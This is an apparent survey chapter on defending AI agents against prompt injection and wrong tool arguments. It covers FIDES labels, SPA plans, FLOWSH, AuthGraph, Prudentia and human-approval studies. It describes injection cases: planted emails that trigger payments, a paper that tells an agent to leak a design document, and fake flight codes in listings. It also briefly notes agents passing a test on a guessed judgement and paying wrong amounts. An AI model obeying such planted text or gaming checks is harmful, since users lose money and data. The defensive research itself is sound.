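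Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested an allowlist that offered only the tools suited to the user's apparent intent. With GPT-5.6-Terra, none of 43 attacks succeeded when the allowlist was on, but only one had succeeded without any protection, so the test can't show that the list helped.

In Shaw's audit of a benchmark, a scorer that counted any use of the attacker's target tool as a success reported a success rate of 21.7% across 258 attack runs. When the scorer also checked the arguments, the rate was 1.2%. The target was often a tool that the user's task needed anyway, such as a database query, so the tool's name alone didn't show whether the attack had succeeded. An allowlist that checks only names likewise can't distinguish legitimate calls to such a tool from malicious ones.

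A fixed plan also restricts the order of the calls. In *SPA*, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan, including any branches and loops, before any tool runs. The planning model never receives the tools' results, so planted text in them can't add a step. With this protection alone, only four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, all in banking tasks. However, even with a fixed plan, an attacker's account number can still end up in a payment the user requested.

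### Schemas, limits and lists of values

Other rules restrict the arguments. A schema can require the payment amount to be a number, a limit can cap it at $500, and a list can name the permitted payees. The limit would stop the $1,200 payment whether the agent misread the invoice, believed an attacker or learned a bad habit in training. But it would also block payment of a genuine bill for $1,200, and it would let the agent pay $480 on an invoice for $120.

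Shaw also tested rules of this kind, which rejected destructive database commands, file paths outside the permitted area and email addresses that weren't on a list. With these rules, one of the 43 attacks succeeded, as it had without protection.

Limits and lists work best when someone can state the acceptable values in advance. In the refund case described earlier, a developer couldn't do that, but could require the amount to come from the order record.

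### Trusted and untrusted labels

Information-flow control enforces rules about where values come from. It labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built this way.

Its simplest labels for origin are `T` for trusted and `U` for untrusted. The user's request is normally trusted, while the body of an email from outside is not. When the agent combines data, the software joins their labels, and the result is untrusted if any part of it is:

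`T ⊔ T = T`, `T ⊔ U = U`, `U ⊔ U = U`

A second label records who may read the data. When data is combined, only people who may read every part may read the result. If the user and the accountant may read the ledger, and the user and the plumber may read the invoice, then a summary of both may go only to the user.

Since anything in a model's context can influence a tool call, the cautious approach is to give each call the joined label of the whole conversation. But then a single untrusted email makes every later call untrusted, and a strict rule would stop the agent from doing anything important.

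FIDES avoids this by hiding data. When a tool returns data that would make a trusted conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_email_0`. The model can use that name as an argument, and FIDES substitutes the real value just before the tool runs. The call stays trusted even though the hidden value is still labeled untrusted.

When the agent needs only part of a hidden email, such as an account number, it can query a second, quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. The answer goes into another untrusted variable. The main model can also read a variable directly, but this makes the conversation untrusted.

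### Three payments under one policy

The strictest policy that Costa and colleagues describe allows an important call with arguments `a_1` to `a_n` only if

`label(call) ⊔ label(a_1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(a_n) = T`

which means that the call and every argument must be trusted. They also suggest a finer policy for a messaging tool, in which the call and the recipient must be trusted but the message need not be. A similar policy for `send_money` would be

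`allow if label(call) = T and label(recipient) = T and label(amount) = T`

The first condition guards against wrong actions and the other two against wrong arguments. The memo has no conditions. The policy has different effects on three payments.

In the first case, the user asks the agent to read the day's email and deal with anything urgent. The agent opens a stranger's email demanding a payment, and the conversation becomes untrusted. When the model then calls `send_money`, the call is untrusted, so it fails the first condition. The recipient and amount fail too, because the model wrote them in the same untrusted conversation.

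In the second case, the user asks the agent to pay Reed Plumbing $120, using the account number in the company's latest email. The agent keeps the email hidden and has the quarantined model extract the number. The call and the amount are trusted because they follow from the user's request. Only the condition on the recipient fails, because the account number comes from the email.

In the third case, the user gives the account number and the amount, and asks the agent to copy the memo from the email. Only the memo is untrusted, so the payment goes through.

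| Case | Call | Recipient | Amount | Memo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email triggers the payment | U | U | U | U | Blocked by all three conditions |
| Email supplies the account number | T | U | T | T | Blocked by the condition on the recipient |
| Email supplies the memo | T | T | T | U | Allowed |

The policy blocks the second payment even if the email is genuine. It would also block the simple request to pay the plumber's latest invoice, because the amount appears only in an email. Costa and colleagues describe a richer label that lists everyone who might have written a piece of data. A policy could then accept an amount that only Reed Plumbing could have written and reject one that a stranger could have written. This requires a reliable way to verify the sender. Costa and colleagues used only the two simple labels in their tests.

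### Tasks whose steps the agent can fix in advance

Hiding data is most useful when the agent can choose its calls without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the tools return. If `D` is the set of possible states of the user's data, and `Solutions(d)` is the set of call sequences and responses that solve the task in state `d`, the condition is

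`⋂ Solutions(d) ≠ ∅`, taken over every `d` in `D`

The task "Forward the plumber's latest invoice to my accountant" is data-independent because the agent can read the email into a variable and send that variable. "Send my accountant a summary of the invoice" is also data-independent if the quarantined model writes the summary into another variable.

The task "Pay the invoice if it matches the order, and otherwise query it" is data-dependent because the right action depends on the invoice's contents. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the main model receives only that answer. A developer can accept an untrusted yes or no where the policy would reject untrusted text, because a single bit can't carry an instruction. But an attacker who controls the email could still change a no to a yes and cause a wrong action.

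### What FIDES stopped and what it completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against a plain agent, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the model could still open variables and follow instructions it read there. With the checks on, none succeeded. These counts exclude runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues did not, such as those where the policy blocked the attacker's call or the attack changed only the wording of the agent's answer.

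The zero doesn't show that FIDES would stop the second payment above. For these tests, Costa and colleagues gave `send_money` and most other tools a simpler policy that checks the label of the call and ignores the labels of its arguments. An agent that had kept the email hidden could therefore have sent the money to an account number from that email. The result is good evidence that labels can prevent attackers from triggering actions, but it provides little evidence about corrupted values.

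The policies also blocked legitimate work. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without any attack.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Plain agent, no policies | Plain agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

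Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In travel, the policies let the agent use many of the tools after reading untrusted text, so hiding data helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled them better. With o1, FIDES completed an average of 61% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 44% for a plain agent under the same policies.

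Hiding data can also lead an agent to decide on less evidence. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the agent judged by the amounts, decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password. It broke no rule and passed the test without seeing what the payment was for.

### Data that an agent keeps between requests

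Suppose an agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent rereads the saved text while planning, an instruction planted in it on Monday could take effect on Tuesday. *SPA* deals with this by showing the planner only a description of each saved item, such as its format and what it represents. The saved value returns only when the plan runs, and it keeps its original label.

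Because each plan states in advance which values go where, SPA can check the labels before any tool runs. If a branch depends on untrusted data, SPA treats every step inside that branch as untrusted. It also sets one requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so a `send_money` tool that required trusted input would reject the third payment above because its memo is untrusted. *SPA* suggests separate requirements for each argument as one way to recover some of the lost work.

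When an earlier request had stored the needed data, later plans by SPA's agent still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with label checks, compared with 95.4% without them. Attacks almost never succeeded in either case, but they weren't designed to stay inactive between requests, so the test provides little evidence about delayed attacks.

### Shell commands and their effects

Because one shell tool covers every command, FLOWSH, the monitored shell mentioned earlier, applies its policies to what a command reads, changes and sends. It joins the label of the agent's conversation with the labels of every file the command opens and every server it contacts:

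`label(command) = label(conversation) ⊔ labels(files) ⊔ labels(servers)`

The command's changes to files go into a temporary layer that later steps of the same command can read but the rest of the computer can't. When the command ends, FLOWSH compares the command's label with the policy for each changed file, then applies or discards all the changes together. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it.

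Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to compare a confidential project with related work. One of the papers the agent downloads contains an instruction to install a comparison program that would send the project's design document to an attacker. Installing software and running a program on a local file are both normal in a shell. FLOWSH would stop and prompt the user because untrusted text has influenced a command that changes a protected folder, and because confidential data is about to leave for a server that isn't allowed to receive it.

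Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol, assuming an attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the planted text. When no one was available to approve blocked actions, none of 40 attacks succeeded, while all 51 attacks succeeded in a permissive sandbox. On office tasks, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all six that used untrusted but public data. It completed only six of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data, because most of those tasks needed an action that the policy couldn't distinguish from a leak.

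### Sources that the user authorized

Labeling values as trusted or untrusted can't always distinguish a right value from a wrong one. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. The listing and the real flight results are both untrusted because they come from outside. A policy that accepts untrusted flight codes will accept the fake one, but rejecting them all would prevent the agent from booking any flight.

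Wang, Li and Tian's AuthGraph system specifies a permitted source for each important argument. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes the expected steps and specifies, for example, that the flight code must come from the flight search. A checker compares this plan with what the agent does. It blocks calls to unauthorized tools once the plan has ended, has a model judge other unexpected calls, and looks for each argument's value in the results of the permitted source. The fake code appears only in the hotel results, so the checker should reject it.

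Wang and colleagues removed each check in turn, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 79% |
| All checks | 1% | 76% |
| Without the block after the plan ends | 12% | 78% |
| Without the check on unexpected tools | 21% | 77% |
| Without the check on arguments | 18% | 77% |

Removing either the check on unexpected tools or the check on arguments let about a fifth of the attacks through, which is the most direct evidence that an agent needs both kinds of rule. The exact proportions depend on AgentDojo's mixture of attacks, and the argument check would probably matter more on a benchmark of tampered tasks.

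However, if a value doesn't appear word for word in the permitted source, the argument check has a model decide whether to accept it. Under its published instructions, the model should approve the value unless it can quote a planted instruction to use it, and should not treat an untraceable value as evidence of an attack. If the model followed these instructions literally, it would accept the fake flight code, because the flight results contain no planted instruction to use it. The check would also do little against false statements of fact.

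### Costs in completed tasks, time and tokens

The next table compares each system, in its main test, with a similar agent that lacked the checks. The models and tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Test and model | Completed without checks | Completed with checks | Attacks that succeeded with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 0 |
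| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | Office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol | 94% | 59% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79% | 76% | 1% |

The FIDES figures are simple averages over the four settings, and FIDES is compared with the plain agent. SPA is compared with its own fixed plan without labels. The label check rejected about 53% of SPA's plans, usually because an untrusted result would have become an argument to a tool that required trusted input. FLOWSH's figures are for runs in which nobody could approve a blocked action. When a simulated ideal user could approve blocked actions, the agent completed 88% of the tasks and asked for 1.2 approvals per completed task.

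AuthGraph loses far less work because it accepts outside data from an authorized source, while the other three often have to block it. But it lacks the firm guarantee of fixed rules about labels, because some of its decisions depend on a language model's judgement. Its results also exclude two successful attacks in which the user had told the agent to act on the contents of a file or message that an attacker had altered. Wang and colleagues argue that the user had authorized those actions. That is a reasonable limit for a security rule, but the user would still get the wrong result.

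The checks also take time and tokens. AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens. With FLOWSH, completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens than in the permissive sandbox. A single shell call took 0.4 to 1 second instead of less than 0.1, mostly because FLOWSH had to identify the files a command had read and look up their labels.

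### Errors that pass every check

A trusted source can be wrong. If someone tampers with the flight search itself, AuthGraph accepts the false code because it comes from the authorized tool. The shop manager who typed $800 instead of $80 is also a trusted source, so the mistaken refund passes every condition on labels.

Labels don't catch the model's own bad choices either. Suppose the user's trusted list of payees contains Reed Plumbing and Hill Electrical, and the agent picks the wrong one. The call, the recipient and the amount are all trusted, so the payment goes through. Payments also go through for the agent that has learned to pay one cent per invoice, because it writes that amount itself in a trusted conversation. FLOWSH's tested policy would let an agent working from trusted data erase the archive of old invoices with an unwanted `--delete` in a shell command. Kim and colleagues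 note that stricter policies could limit such mistakes, but those policies would probably require more approvals or prevent more legitimate work.

Rules about values, such as one that compares each refund with the order record, can catch some of these errors whatever caused them. But each kind of task needs its own rule, and the comparison fails if the record is wrong.

None of these checks can detect a call that the agent fails to make. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also examine the history of calls, so a developer could forbid any payment until the agent has looked up the order. That rule would catch a skipped lookup, but to catch a skipped payment, the software would have to inspect the result when the run ends.

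The rules can also be wrong. In SPA, people set the trust requirements for every tool, and a mistake can block safe work or let an attack through. AuthGraph has a model write new rules for each request, and if the model doesn't specify a source for the recipient, the checker accepts any recipient.

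## Human approval of actions and of values

When no rule can determine whether a call is right, the software can request a person's approval. By clicking "Approve", the person confirms both that the agent should take this kind of step now and that every value in it is correct. A user who wanted only a summary of the plumber's invoice can reject a payment immediately, because they know what they asked for. If the user did ask for the payment, they have to check the amount and account number against a document they may not have open. If the invoice could be forged, they also need an older invoice or the company's list of suppliers.

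### What permissions attach to in current products

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes several tiers of approval for different types of tool in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users can add rules that combine a tool's name with a pattern for its argument. In the examples in *The Permissions System*, `Read(src/*)` lets the agent read files in one folder, and `Bash(git *)` lets it use the shell to run any command of git, a program that tracks versions of code. If the tool's name identifies the action, both rules restrict an argument. But `Bash(git *)` allows both `git status`, which only reports information, and `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved changes.

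Anthropic's software for building agents lets a developer approve nearly every call to a tool, whatever its arguments, by listing only the tool's name.

The "don't ask again" button is narrower. Anthropic offers it only when the prompt can display everything the button would allow, so the saved rule covers only what the user was shown. If a file search also deletes the files it finds, the user can approve only that one command. Rules that block a call apply in every mode, including the one that skips prompts.

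Many users choose broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. In this mode, a classifier checks each call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

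*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Other products give the reviewer very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes requests in ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context. Most requests in the products it surveyed show a raw command on one line.

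A misleading label can also hide a wrong action. In a case from *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a user asks a browser agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a "Save draft" button that sends $5,000 to a criminal. If the confirmation prompt repeats the button's label, it matches the user's request, so the user approves it.

### How often people approve unwanted actions

Reviewers say they pay most attention to the kind of action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 77% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when it was unexpected. Only 32% said they checked which file a request named. Reviewers therefore have less reason to look closely at an expected request with one wrong value.

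People may not check what they say they check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and 110 got past both the testers and the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It doesn't report whether the danger lay in the kind of command or in its target.

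Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested unrequested actions more directly. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group judged every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to judge. A third group first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The table gives the share of approval requests that people granted.

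| Unrequested action | Judged everything | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
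| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People could recognize all of these as extra actions without looking anything up, but they approved many of them, perhaps because an airport call or travel insurance seemed helpful. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so people still made most decisions when asked for approval. This group's high rate is less certain than the others because it covers only the requests that the rules didn't settle, and Yan added people to the group after random assignment had ended.

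Each request showed the data, recipient or amount involved, and none of those values was false. The study therefore measures how people judge wrong actions but not how they judge wrong arguments.

### Whether people notice altered values

The most direct tests of altered values come from online banking and predate AI agents. Some banks text customers a code to authorize each transfer, along with the recipient's account number. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied this safeguard in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, they simulated a bank in which the account number in the message differed from the one the customer intended. The altered number fooled people 21% of the time when at least five digits differed, and 61% of the time when only one did.

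*IntegriScreen* (2020) reports better results for people who typed in payment details while a phone monitored their screen. They caught 51 of 56 attacks, each of which changed three characters. They were copying the details from paper or a second screen, so they had the correct values in front of them, unlike many people who review an agent's payment.

People in both banking tests caught a larger share of errors than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. This might be because wrong values are easier to notice than wrong actions, or because the bank customers were checking transfers they had set up themselves, while Anthropic's testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts. None of these studies compared the two directly by giving the same reviewers both kinds of error in an agent's requests.

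Studies of agents' finished work show that people miss plausible wrong values. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

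Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers agent-written code that was correct, visibly broken or silently wrong. Participants readily identified the fault in the visibly broken code, which failed the supplied tests. They fixed the silently wrong code, which passed the tests, in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

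If we classify errors by plan, both types of fault count as wrong arguments, because writing the code was the right step in every case. One type was much easier to catch because a failed test pointed to it. A wrong account number in a payment request usually comes with no such warning.

### Prudentia and the choice between approving and endorsing

Agents can make better use of people's limited attention by asking for it less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built to do this. Prudentia extends FIDES, which hides untrusted data in variables and checks labels before each tool call. When a call breaks the policy, Prudentia can ask a person to approve it instead of blocking it.

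Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent depends on people in two ways. Let `v_i` be the number of calls in task `i` that break the policy and so need a person. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

`HITL load = Σ v_i`, over completed tasks

The task completion rate with at most `k` interventions is

`TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v_i ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)`

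Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth after asking for approval five times. Its HITL load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. The five requests in the failed task don't count toward the load, because Kolluri and colleagues expect a user to stop an agent that keeps asking without making progress. An agent can lower its load by completing fewer tasks, so a low load is little evidence of a good agent without the completion rate.

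Prudentia has access to the labels on its data and the policy for each tool, so it can look for a plan that complies with those policies. Before it opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs to and which tool calls will follow. It can also ask the user to endorse the data in the variable, which means declaring it trusted. If the user does, the agent can read the data without making its later calls untrusted.

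Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an important tool call. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, the user has to approve each of the ten calls, whereas endorsing the email covers them all with one decision. If the agent only needs to report what an email contains, it can read the email without asking for endorsement or approval, because no important call will follow.

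They ran four agents on AgentDojo, five times each. The basic agent asks about every important call, much as GitHub Copilot Chat asks before using tools that aren't read-only. The second agent adds labels and asks only when a call breaks the policy. The table gives the averages for the newest and oldest of the four models they tried.

| Agent | GPT-5: completed | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: HITL load | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: HITL load |
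|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks. With o4-mini, it cut the intervention load from 36.8 to 19.2, but task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, the load fell only from 18.8 to 16.4, while TCR@0 rose from 50.1% to 59.1%. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on both measures of autonomy, so the method seems to need a model that plans well. Prudentia also costs more, at about 4 to 6 cents per task with GPT-4o, roughly twice as much as FIDES.

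The results were clearer on WASP, which tests browser agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Across four models, attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human interventions and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But this was the easiest case for Prudentia's design, because the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

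No people took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues instead assumed that a person would approve the calls in successful tasks and stop those that came from an attack. Anthropic's result casts doubt on the assumption that people would stop the attacks, although a person who sees seven requests may read them more carefully than one who sees fifty.

Endorsement also changes which errors a person can catch. Suppose one item on the to-do list is a payment to a forged account number. Someone who approves each call will see the number in a payment request, while someone who endorses the email has to spot it among nine other items. If the agent later misreads $120 as $1,200, the payment goes through without another request for approval because the email was already endorsed. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit, claiming that labels can replace human approval only for security, not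 for the model's own mistakes.

### Remedies for each kind of error

| Remedy | Wrong action | Wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by kind of action | Draws attention to an unexpected payment or deletion | Helps only if the reviewer knows the right value |
| Threshold on amounts | Catches a large unwanted payment | Catches a large overpayment but not a small payment to the wrong account |
| Value shown beside its source | Little help if every value is correct | Exposes a mismatch but not a false source |
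| Delay and undo | Works if someone notices in time | Works too, but a small error is easier to overlook |
| Review afterwards | The log contains an extra or missing step | Someone has to compare values with records |

People already seem willing to divide work with agents by kind of action. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) wanted browser agents to handle routine steps but wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves. When they supervised an agent on manipulative web pages, they were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks. Supervising also required them to split their attention between the agent's written plan and the live page.

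Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is also a good way to catch wrong actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than errors. Reviewers also can't catch a wrong amount if the agent looks it up only after they approve the plan.

The most promising remedy for wrong arguments is to display each value with its origin. The card in *The Verifiable Action Card* would list the operation (a transfer), the recipient and the amount, and mark all three as coming from the web page. In the refund case described earlier, an approval request could show the proposed $1,074.99, from the buyer's message, next to the $899.99 in the order record, so the reviewer could see the conflict without opening another window.

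Evidence on the screen can also give false reassurance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the screenshots that supported them. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the older display. The questions in this study involved long trails of evidence. An approval request that compares two account numbers might work better, but that would need to be tested separately.

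Being able to undo an action can limit the damage from either error. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues relied on backups and git to recover from an agent's mistakes, and the researchers recommend that approval requests make clear whether an action is reversible. Holding each transfer until someone has compared it with the order could also limit the damage from wrong payments, but none of the studies discussed here tested such a delay.

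In the survey, 74% of practitioners inspected the agent's changes by hand afterward, and 67% checked its logs or written reasoning. But reviewing afterward is too late for a payment that the bank can't recall, and the aquarium results suggest that reviewers may accept a wrong number if the steps look sensible.

### When more requests mean less scrutiny

The main objection to human approval is that frequent requests train people to approve without reading. In an Anthropic experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most of those commands are probably safe.

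At those rates, asking a person to approve fewer calls can catch more of the dangerous ones. Suppose three dangerous calls come late in a long session. A person who has answered every prompt so far will catch 5% of them, or 0.15 on average. If software instead refers only a few calls to a fresh reviewer, including two of the three dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch 17% of those two, or 0.34 on average, which still misses most of the dangerous calls. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument for asking less often, and finds that safety peaks when an agent asks about only some of its actions.

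Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Fatigue doesn't explain everything, though. In Yan's study, the group with a screening model answered 10 approval requests instead of 18, including all seven for actions the user hadn't requested. That group still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The session was probably too short to tire anyone, but the result suggests that referring the right actions to people isn't enough if the request doesn't make clear that the user never asked for the action.

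Automatic review can do some of this work and may catch a wrong argument when the request contains the right one. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch. It would have had less information to check the role against if the user had asked for "the usual role". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

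An organization that relies on human approval can test whether its reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes occasionally giving reviewers a harmless but materially incorrect request, which the software blocks even if they approve it. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests. Such tests might also make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught half of the silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the planted requests included both unneeded payments and needed payments with a wrong account number, the organization could also learn which error its reviewers miss more often.
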